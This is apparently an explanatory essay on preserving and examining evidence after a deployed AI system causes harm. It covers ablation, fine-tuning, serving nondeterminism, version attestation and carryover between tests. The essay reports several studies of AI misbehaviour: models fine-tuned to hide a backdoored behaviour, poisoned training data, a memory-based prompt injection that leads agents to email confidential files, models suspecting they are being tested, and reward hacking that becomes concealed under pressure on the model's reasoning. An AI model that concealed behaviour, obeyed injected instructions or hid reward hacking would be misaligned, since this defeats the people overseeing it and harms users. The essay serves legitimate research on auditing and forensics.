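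Li used a form of resampling, taking cached results from a run in which the model had reached the opposite decision and putting them into the current run. Transplanting the eight most influential positions produced between 74% and 79% of the full change in the decision, while transplanting eight random positions produced at most 3.5%. Without the random control, a reader couldn't tell whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

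Engineers can also remove a direction instead of a whole component. If r is a direction of length 1, the formula is

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h·r is the score a linear probe would give. It measures how much of the activation lies along r, and the formula subtracts that amount. For example, the direction for formality could be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

For h = (2, 1), the score is 2, and the formula gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

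For h = (5, 5), the score is 7, and the formula gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The two activations started with very different amounts of formality and ended up identical. Someone who sees only (0.8, −0.6) can't tell whether it came from one of these two or from any of the countless others that give the same result. An engineer who recorded the score can restore the original by adding the formality back, since (0.8, −0.6) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1).

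Even so, the alteration is temporary if the engineer makes it while the model runs. The ablation irreversibly removes the score from one activation in one request, but it doesn't change the weights. The model will compute (2, 1) again if someone gives it the same input without the ablation.

### Changing the weights

The same arithmetic has a lasting effect when an engineer applies it to the weights. Some of a model's weight matrices add their results to the activations. Each column of such a matrix has as many numbers as an activation, so the engineer can apply the formula once to every column and save the result. From then on, that matrix adds nothing along r, whatever the input.

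A column that held (2, 1) and a column that held (5, 5) would now both hold (0.8, −0.6). Running the model again doesn't bring back the old values, because the engineer overwrote the weights that held them. If nobody kept a backup, a later examiner can't measure how strongly the original model expressed formality, or how that feature affected its advice. In that case, the edit meets both parts of ASTM's definition.

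A weight edit can also change more than the engineer intended. Li compared edits to the cache with two methods of editing the weights, including ROME, which rewrites a single stored fact. The weight edits damaged decisions unrelated to the intended one.

Fine-tuning alters the weights less predictably. The training software runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Nobody can work out the original weights from the final ones alone.

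But some fine-tuning is easy to undo. In a method called LoRA, engineers freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a pair of much smaller matrices whose product they add to an original matrix. They can get the original model back by detaching the adapter. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds about 67 million numbers, an adapter of rank 64 has only about one million. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes a system that trains an adapter while using the same frozen model to answer users' requests.

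An engineer who merges an adapter into a model's weights can't recover the original weights without a saved copy of either those weights or the adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter to give a model its hidden behaviour and another to make it conceal that behaviour, then merged the two by adding them together. Somebody who has only the sum can't tell how much of each number came from which adapter. Even subtracting a saved adapter from the merged weights may not restore the original values exactly, because computers store weights with limited precision and round the results.

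Their study also shows how fine-tuning can make a later black-box test less informative. After the first stage of training, the models often admitted their hidden behaviour when an investigator asked about it. After the second stage, they did so far less often. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted this result because they were building a difficult benchmark. The supplier of the financial assistant could accidentally cause a milder version of the same effect by fine-tuning the model to fix the fraud before the regulator questions it.

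### Testing a live service

So far, the evaluator could have been the system's only user, but a live service has others. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that programs that serve language models at scale combine many people's requests into a single pass through the model. The mix changes at every step as new requests arrive and old ones finish.

Changing the weights of a live model affects everyone using it, and Li found that such edits contaminated other requests running at the same time. Steering can be more selective, but only if engineers identify at each step which rows of the combined activations belong to the conversation they want to steer.

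Passive reading requires the same bookkeeping, and mistakes are easy to make. Khatri's *Undercurrent* is an open-source library for running probes inside a serving program. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the obvious place to collect activations from Llama-family models gives the output of one sublayer instead of the running total that researchers usually train probes on. An examiner who collected activations there would leave the system unaltered but record the wrong evidence.

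A probe can also slow the service. Khatri's library offers two modes. In the first, the software waits for the probe's result before continuing, so that it can stop a harmful reply. On vLLM, this wait can delay every request in the batch. In the second, the software copies the activations into a queue and continues while the probe processes them separately.

Khatri tested the queue with a deliberately slow probe on GPT-2, a small model, running on a laptop. When the software discarded whatever didn't fit in the queue, replies took no longer to generate, but the probe missed about half of the activations. When Khatri made the software wait so that nothing was lost, the model generated 53% fewer tokens per second. An investigator who wants a complete record may have to accept the delay or collect the record outside the live service. With faster probes, any slowdown was too small to distinguish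 from ordinary variation. Khatri has not measured the slowdown on the GPUs that large services use.

Khatri's probes also require engineers to turn off a feature that saves these services time. *CoRun* (2026) describes how a serving program can record a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it with one command instead of issuing each operation separately. The probes depend on small pieces of code that run between the operations, and a replay skips that code.

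In principle, using a CUDA graph affects only speed. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) measured a single pass through one model and found that a CUDA graph cut the time spent issuing commands from 19.4 to 10 milliseconds. The output scores were exactly the same with and without it. That model generates text differently from most chatbots, and one pass can't establish that every serving program preserves the scores.

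Extra instrumentation can affect an AI system's answers too. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software that served Claude made some of its responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces one of them to a shortcut for choosing the most likely next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only under some conditions, which included seemingly unrelated ones such as whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who turned on these tools to study the bad answers could have made them disappear or caused new ones.

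Despite these difficulties, several companies now read activations in production. Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that the model has to compute its activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra computation. At Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues built a probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token as a much larger model processes it. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra GPU for the probe, the service's output fell by only 0.6%.

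A company may use a probe's result to change how its AI system responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for possible cyber misuse. Suspicious conversations go to a second classifier, and most interfaces send any request this system flags to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of cybersecurity tests, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An outside evaluator who ran similar tests on Fable 5 would largely be measuring Opus 4.8, and would need to record which model answered.

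Anthropic at first planned to go further with requests that might help others develop frontier AI models. According to the original announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company would limit the model's effectiveness through changed prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after what Willison describes as widespread outrage among researchers. Under that plan, an evaluator with only black-box access could have mistaken a steered model's answers for the ordinary model's.

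Some tests that require white-box access are non-destructive, and some that require only a chat window are destructive. The engineers could replay the saved client conversations and read the activations without changing the assistant, while the regulator's enquiries could alter the evidence by adding to the assistant's customer history.

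## Does copying the weights make the order unimportant?

Examiners of physical objects run the gentlest test first because they usually have only one item. A model's weights are numbers in a file, so the supplier's engineers can copy them as often as they like and compare hashes to show that every copy is exact. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

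The engineers can therefore work on a fork, a separate running copy that they can test without touching the original. They could ablate a direction in one fork, fine-tune another, and delete both afterward. A blood sample can't be copied this way, so each portion that one laboratory uses leaves less for the next. ASTM's exemplars don't fully solve the problem for physical evidence, because another housing of the same make may lack the flaw that caused the fire, whereas a fork has the same weights as the original, including any flaws.

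Copying also removes the conflict between examiners. A fingerprint examiner and a DNA analyst have to negotiate because they need the same sheet of paper. The regulator and the engineers could each work on their own copy at the same time, and if one was ruined, the supplier could make another. A rule about order would then protect nothing, and might delay the tests most likely to find the cause.

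Copying the weights does make the order unimportant for the weights themselves. An engineer who has saved a verified copy can ablate or retrain the model first, and later examiners can still test the original weights as long as they can get the copy. But the weights are only one part of a deployed system, and most of the other parts are harder to copy.

### Nine layers of evidence

The full order of volatility that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose has nine layers, starting with the evidence that disappears soonest. The last column below applies it to the financial assistant, assuming that the firm runs the assistant's software and the supplier runs the model.

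| Layer | Can anyone copy it? | Who could copy it here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: activations and the key-value cache | Rarely, and usually only with recording tools installed before the incident | The supplier |
| 2. Context window | Yes, if somebody logged or intercepted it during the request | The firm or the supplier |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Yes, if somebody was capturing traffic at the time | The firm or the supplier, each on its own network |
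| 4. Working memory of the host computers and agent software | In principle, but current tools interpret it poorly | Whoever runs each computer |
| 5. Logs | Usually, if logging was on | The firm and the supplier, each for its own logs |
| 6. Document store | Yes, as it stands at one moment | The firm |
| 7. Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | Yes, if the software kept them | The firm |
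| 8. Weights, including versions saved during training | Yes, exactly | The supplier |
| 9. Training data and records of how the model was trained | Yes, if the developer kept them | The supplier |

The engineers' argument is about layer 8. Nobody can recover the first four layers after the incident unless someone recorded them at the time. The firm can copy its document store and the assistant's memory, but a copy made on Friday may not match what the assistant used on Monday.

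Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that the affected party often has the most trouble reaching the evidence that best explains a failure. They call this the volatility-reachability inversion. Training data may survive for years and show that somebody poisoned the model, but it usually stays with the developer. Activations disappear almost at once. The affected firm, which is likely to notice the harm first, mostly holds evidence that lasts longer than activations but not as long as training data.

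A firm can prepare before anything goes wrong by arranging a private deployment, in which the model runs in an environment that the firm controls or audits. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such deployments, which are common in finance. With this arrangement, the firm may be able to preserve the weights itself, or at least check that the supplier has done so.

### What the three investigators can find

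In the incident Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, the firm holds the logs, prompts, customer histories, document store, and records of tool calls and policy checks. It finds that the suspect document doesn't reproduce the steering on its own, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. The supplier holds the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training configuration. Its engineers estimate how much individual training examples contributed to the behaviour, and trace the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

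The regulator's team has little more than transcripts and whatever the firm hands over. It builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant, and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But the team can't tell whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the material the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence in the supplier's conclusion as high, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low.

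They invented the incident, so these ratings illustrate their argument and don't measure anything. They also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models. Still, a copy of the weights would have settled little in this case. The supplier needed the training data to find the poisoned examples, and only the firm's records could show what the suspect document did. The supplier had a perfect copy, but the regulator couldn't examine it.

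### Why an exact copy may answer differently

If the supplier does give the regulator a fork, and the regulator's team sends it one of the original client enquiries, the fork may give good advice.

One reason is chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the assistant recommended the fraudulent product in 1% of conversations, an examiner who ran a hundred conversations would have about a 37% chance of never seeing it do so (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

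Examiners can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. But outside evaluators may not have access to this setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature and two related settings from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

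Even at temperature zero, rounding can change an answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The software that runs models on GPUs may add long lists of numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a user's answer can therefore depend on which other requests share the server.

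These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The software always picked the most probable token, and Khatri changed only the number of prompts processed together. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, 2.1% of the paired runs differed at the first token and 25% had diverged by the twentieth. With 32-bit numbers, none of the 5,610 comparisons for each model diverged.

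Passive reading was much more repeatable. When Khatri's probes read the same prompt under different batch sizes and number formats, only 0.076% of their classifications changed. When they read generated text that had diverged, 12.9% changed. An examiner who replays a saved conversation and reads the activations can therefore expect nearly the same result as the last examiner, but having the model write the answer again may produce a different answer.

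*LLM-42* (2026) reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang each have a mode that removes the effect of batching, but that engineers largely confine it to debugging and verification because it is slow. In one test, a single request that needed this mode cut the whole batch's output by 56%. An examiner with a private fork can accept the delay, but the mode only makes the fork's answers repeatable. They may still differ from the answer the client received, because the original conversation probably ran in an ordinary batch.

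The rest of the serving software can also change a model's answers. Reusing a key-value cache should in principle leave an answer unchanged, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, and therefore the rounding, even when a request runs alone. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

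*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure to reproduce a result. Leong tested whether AI agents that had saved an attacker's instruction in memory would later email a confidential document to the attacker. With one defence in place, the model Qwen-3-32B sent the document in none of 40 runs in April and in all 40 runs in June. In a fresh rerun, it sent the document in none of seven runs. The weights are openly available, so a supplier's quiet update is an unlikely explanation. Leong attributes the June result to the conditions of those runs and draws no general conclusion from it. An examiner who had run only the June tests would have had 40 consistent but misleading results.

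Leong's work also shows how a missing document can make a vulnerable model look safe. In an early screen of 21 leading models, the agents could not retrieve the document containing the attacker's instruction, and the attack appeared to fail. When Leong put the document in the store and tested 29 models, 18 of them sent the confidential file at least once. If the firm had cleaned up its document store before anyone saved a copy of the store, a fork of the financial assistant might pass every test for the same reason.

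### When the supplier changes the system

A regulator without a copy of the model has to question the live service, which may no longer be the system that misled the clients. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their deployed models. None of them reveals in its API responses how it routed a request, so an outsider may not know which model answered.

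Model names can also mislead, because a company may change the model a name refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. All nine companies offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but Abraham and Bucknall found only five that document a way to stay on a fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to.

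A model's system prompt may change even when its version stays fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or faulty updates. An examiner with only a copy of Grok's weights would have missed the altered prompts.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides some evidence about how common such changes are. The study sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the token probabilities. It concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for models whose weights anyone can download. The study had no independent record of when changes had happened, so it counted only large shifts, which made false alarms less likely but probably missed smaller changes.

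In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

### Proving which system answered

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped binding between an observed behaviour and the specific model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. Investigators can use a hash of the weights to show that two files are identical, but not that either file produced, for example, the advice a client received in March.

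Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that publishes enough for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so a company may have a reliable internal record that they couldn't see. Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request.

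One check that customers can run without the provider's help is model equality testing, which compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers who tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in mid-2024 found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Customers of a closed model don't have reference weights, so they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. If the financial firm had sent the supplier's model a fixed set of questions every week and kept the replies, it might have been able to show that the model had changed, though not how.

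Researchers have proposed stronger methods, all of which need the provider to cooperate:

- *AEX* (2026) proposes adding a digital signature to existing APIs that ties each request to its output.
- *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server running inside protected hardware. The server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in a signed report, so an outsider can identify the model without seeing it.
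- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, built a prototype that produces a mathematical proof for a single response. It ties the response to weights, number formats, hidden prompts and a sampling rule that the provider committed to in advance, without revealing them.

Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect, and that protected hardware only moves the customer's trust to the chip maker. The objection to receipts is fair if the provider lies from the start. A receipt would still help the regulator, because the provider would have to name a version before anyone knew there would be an investigation and could not easily change its account later.

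Song's prototype is far from everyday use. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time, and under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The proof also doesn't establish that what outside tools returned was true, so a corrupted document could have misled a model that the provider had served honestly. In late 2026, parts of attestation exist as designs and prototypes, but the regulator in this case would almost certainly have to rely on the supplier's word.

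### Retired models

Suppliers also withdraw models altogether. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires about the model's development and use, and to keep the transcripts with a report. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

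The commitment rules out the worst outcome, in which nobody can ever examine the model again. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that it went beyond anything other AI labs had done, and that practical ways to preserve access to old models were still needed.

Anthropic has since kept at least one retired model available. In its update on Opus 3, the company announced that the model would stay available to paid Claude subscribers after its retirement, and by request on the API. Normally, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and once the model is retired, requests to it through Anthropic's own API return an error. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A regulator who received a complaint in December about that model's advice would have to ask Anthropic for special access. The company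 hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

The commitment also covers only weights and reports, not system prompts, filters, serving software or records of conversations, and Anthropic couldn't keep a customer's document store. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models, while the commitment is to keep their weights for as long as the company exists.

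Some of those records are now moving to customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. On 23 November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This is good for privacy, but a firm that deletes its own records may be deleting the only copy.

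OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows that a deployed system can disappear before its model does. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, but made no change to the API at that time. Developers could still question GPT-4o through the API, but nobody could question it inside ChatGPT, with the product's instructions and features.

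### What a sufficient snapshot contains

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at a known moment. For the financial assistant, a sufficient one would include:

- the weights and any adapters, with their hashes and number format
- the serving software and its settings, including the type of hardware, the sampling settings and, where they exist, the random seed and batch records
- the system prompt, tool definitions, permissions, filters and routing rules
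- the document store with its search index, and the assistant's memory
- the full text that the model received in the disputed conversations, its replies, and the results of its tool calls, all with timestamps
- the training and fine-tuning data, if poisoning is a possible cause.

Neither the firm nor the supplier could save all of this alone. They would have to agree on a moment and each save its own part as it was then, because a memory file from Monday and a document store from Friday would describe an assistant that never existed. They should start with whatever will disappear soonest, and either pause the live assistant or record any changes it makes while they work. The regulator would need its own copy, or a sealed one held by someone all three trust.

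If the engineers save the assistant's memory as well as its weights, they can ablate the model before or after the regulator questions it, as long as both work on forks whose tools can't send real emails or execute real transactions. If they save only the weights, the order still matters, because a few days of test enquiries to the live assistant could change the memory that the next examiner needs.

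They should also check the snapshot before anyone alters a fork. They could send the saved conversations to several fresh forks many times and compare how often the steering appears there and in the logs. If the assistant steered clients in 30 of 100 similar logged conversations and the forks never do, the snapshot probably lacks something that contributed to the steering. An engineer who then ablated a fork and saw no steering would learn nothing about the cause.

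## Can a black-box test change the system, and how would one find out?

The regulator's team never touches the financial assistant's weights, but its questions can still cause carryover, the effect of an earlier test on the result of a later one. Each question adds text to a conversation, and the assistant may save some of that text in its memory. If the team later publishes its questions, a developer may train the next model on them. Carryover can appear as soon as the next answer in a conversation, though it may take months when it happens through training.

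### Earlier questions in the same conversation

When an evaluator asks a model 20 questions in one conversation, the model answers the last one with the first 19 questions and its answers already in its context window.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how much earlier exchanges in a conversation affect a model's yes-or-no judgements. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation, and then again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 constructed exchanges in which the model appeared to have judged other items. The earlier answers were either 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times and collected about 84,000 responses.

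In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave in fresh conversations. Chance explains little of this, because repeated answers in fresh conversations agreed about 97% of the time. The average effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied without a history, and those borderline cases are often the ones an evaluator most wants to understand. The main weakness is that Temkit could not classify about 7% of the responses as a clear "yes" or "no". Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the average effect almost disappears.

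Temkit's study shows that earlier answers alter later ones, but the direction of the shift is less clear. For a mostly negative history, the study scores the change in the probability of "no", and the average was about −11 percentage points. That means "no" became less likely, although Temkit concludes that a history of judgements pushes models towards "no". The paper's examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time in fresh conversations, and accepted all five every time after a run of mostly "no" answers. When Temkit recorded token probabilities for two models, all four histories tried made "yes" more likely. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use the study to correct for a bias in a known direction.

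Five earlier exchanges had about the same average effect as fifty. Temkit also placed five slanted exchanges at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced conversation of 50 exchanges, and found shifts of 36 to 39 points in all three cases. But balanced conversations of that length had moved the same two models by 30 and 45 points without any slanted exchanges, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift the slanted exchanges caused.

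In a control experiment, Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgements with 50 trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the shift on code review fell from 30 points to 5, and chance could explain the remaining 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 45 points to 18. In these two small models, earlier questions of the same kind affected later answers much more than unrelated questions did.

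Temkit then had three small models build up their own histories by judging all 21 items on a subject in one conversation. In the fixed order, seven items that clearly deserved a "yes" came first, followed by seven borderline ones and then seven that clearly deserved a "no". The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% where the last group began.

The paper's main text describes this as dramatic drift. But a model that judged each item without any history would also have said "no" more often towards the end, because the bad items were concentrated there. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that its design can't separate the two explanations. On average, answers in this order differed from fresh ones by only 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. The order of the items therefore probably accounts for much of the rise, although opposite shifts on different items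 could have cancelled out in the average.

When Temkit mixed the items in a balanced order, the answers showed no trend by position, but carryover still made them differ from fresh answers by about 12 points on average. An evaluator who has to ask many questions in one conversation could shuffle them each time and compare the answers to the same question when it comes early and late. Temkit's simpler advice is to start a fresh conversation for every item.

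### Two questions in either order

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on the questions that came before. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997. Half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then answered the same question about Al Gore. The other half answered about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

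The share of respondents who gave the two men different answers was nearly the same in both orders, 22.1% and 22.5%. Other researchers had found this near-equality, called the QQ equality, across 72 datasets. Kang wanted to know whether a language model's answers would satisfy it too.

A model could satisfy the equality and still have strong order effects. Suppose it answers "yes" to question A 70% of the time when A comes first, and to question B 50% of the time when B comes first. Suppose also that its second answer repeats the first a fifth of the time and is otherwise unaffected by it. B then gets a "yes" 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% of the time when it follows A, and A gets one 66% of the time when it follows B. But the two answers disagree 40% of the time in either order, as the equality requires. Kang proves that any symmetric repetition rule of this kind satisfies the equality exactly.

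Kang's experiment on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, had a more basic problem. Kang asked the model pairs of questions in both orders, kept its first answer in the conversation, and read off the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. These probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs when Kang asked directly, and for 7 of 8 when Kang asked the model to answer as a survey respondent. Several results also changed depending on which label stood for "yes."

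A measure that is already at 0 or 1 is poor at detecting carryover, because only a large effect will change it. If the model gives the same answer before and after a test, the test may have been harmless, or the later question may have been unable to reveal the harm. Questions that the model answers differently across fresh conversations are better for this purpose.

### What an assistant keeps

A fresh conversation gives less protection when an assistant carries notes from one conversation to the next. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out four conditions for stored experience to matter: the system has to preserve it, find it, use it, and act differently as a result. A leftover test enquiry could meet all four and affect a client's advice directly. It could also make a client's older record fail one of them, for example by ranking above it in a search, so that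 the record is still stored but the assistant no longer retrieves it.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, showed how much the order in which records are written to memory can matter. They built an assistant's memory twice from the same records, once in the original order and once in reverse, changing nothing else. Their main memory program grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. In one example, it grouped all four of a user's records together, including one about the joy of making a budget plan with friends, which was needed to answer a later question. The program kept that record when the order was reversed, but in the original order it kept one about other financial activities instead.

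Across 63 questions, the two orders left almost entirely different records in memory, and the reversed order raised accuracy by 44 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tested whether the missing records caused the difference in accuracy. For 33 questions where one order had displaced a single useful record, they varied only that record and kept the prompt the same length.

| Record in the prompt | Correct answers |
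|---|---|
| The useful record, where the program had kept it | 87.5% |
| The record that displaced it | 21.0% |
| The useful record, put back by the researchers | 88.1% |
| Another record that didn't support the answer | 28.0% |

This is strong evidence that the loss of a particular record caused the errors. Putting a record back also helped in all five answering models the researchers tried, though least in the smallest. But Xu and colleagues designed the main program to make such losses easy to study, so these figures don't show how often a commercial assistant would lose something important.

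Reversing a history is also different from adding test enquiries to it. The researchers' second program is more relevant to adding enquiries, because it kept only the three most recent records. If a regulator's enquiries entered a memory with that rule, any three of them would push out everything the assistant had stored about a client. The study added no test enquiries, so this is an inference from the rule, but there is little doubt about it.

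Other memory programs responded differently. One that writes summaries changed their text but still drew mostly on the same records, and another changed its internal notes without changing what the answering model received. A second study, *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave language models a log of earlier strategies and their scores. Attaching the scores to the wrong strategies changed the models' choices, but moving intact entries to new positions did not.

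A small experiment in Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), *STAGE-Claw*, comes closer to the case of leftover test material. The researchers ran the model Qwen3.5-Plus in OpenClaw on four office tasks, such as sorting email and tracking conference deadlines. They moved each task's essential instructions into the agent's memory, then added other entries by hand. With the instructions alone, the agent averaged 67.3 out of 100. The average fell to 44.0 when they added irrelevant entries, 37.3 with contradictory versions of the instructions, and 33.8 with plausible but wrong rules.

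The irrelevant entries are the most troubling for an evaluator, because even a harmless-looking question may leave one behind. But more than half of the drop they caused came from one task, where the score fell from 77 to 23, and two of the four tasks lost only five points. Liang and colleagues present the experiment as a diagnostic and don't generalise from it. In their main benchmark, they avoided the problem by starting a new OpenClaw agent for every run.

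Some systems store experience in their weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes designs that update adapters or other parameters after deployment, based on what the system encounters in use. A user typing questions into a chat window could alter such a system's weights without access to them. Removing one experience is much harder than deleting a text file, because training spreads it across many parameters.

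Evaluators who question a live assistant should therefore log every query, including routine ones. Each may have an effect too small to notice, like a single X-ray dose to a bone, but a later examiner will need to know the total.

### Published tests and later models

Developers train language models partly on text from the public web. If evaluators publish their questions or a model's answers, a later model may learn from them. This doesn't change the original system, but it makes the test less useful for evaluating later models.

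In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this by planting test items in training data. They continued training four small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, they inserted five copies of two benchmarks, on school mathematics and programming, into the first 2 billion tokens. They trained the other version only on clean text.

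The contaminated models' scores jumped soon after the test items appeared in their training data, but their advantage had almost vanished by the end of this training. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the kind of further training that developers do before release, using clean examples. The advantage returned, exceeding two percentage points in all but one of the comparisons they report and reaching four in the smallest model. A developer who checked for contamination only before this last stage would probably have missed it.

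The experiment supports a causal claim because the contaminated and clean models were otherwise trained the same way. However, the gaps are small, and the error estimates leave out chance differences between training runs. Both benchmarks also measure ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn what a test looks like from seeing a published safety test.

This could increase evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Heidari and colleagues tracked two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, through the stages of their training. Their probe could already separate test questions from ordinary requests before any fine-tuning, and it became more accurate after the first round. The share of answers that hinted at a test also rose in that round, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4%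 in the larger.

These results fit the idea that models learn about tests from their training data, but they don't show that published tests are the cause. To find out, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data include such tests, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did for mathematics and programming.

A model can also begin to suspect during a single test that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to help with AI safety research in simulated settings where they could have sabotaged the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Once a model writes down this suspicion, the text becomes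 part of the context for the rest of the test.

The institute's evaluator was another language model, which could rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. Rewinding removes any suspicion the tested model voiced from the context, but it makes suspicion harder to count. Suppose the model says it suspects a test, the evaluator rewinds, and the model voices no suspicion on the second attempt. The rate of suspicion is 100% if researchers count any attempt, 50% if they average the attempts, and 0% if they count only the last one, which would hide the earlier suspicion. Souly and colleagues measured all three.

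They also asked models directly whether a conversation was a test, but only after the conversation had ended. Asking at the start would have put the idea into the context and changed the behaviour they wanted to observe.

### When a developer trains against a test

A developer who learns of a fault from a test will usually try to fix it, so the next evaluator to ask the same questions will be testing the fix. If the model now passes, training may have removed the fault, or only the sign of it that the test detects. New questions about the same fault can sometimes distinguish these cases, because a model that has merely learned the old answers may fail on them.

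A training run at Google shows how the sign of a fault can fade while the fault remains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. Google examined how this affected reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

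Over the run, hacking-related terms appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who judged progress by the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

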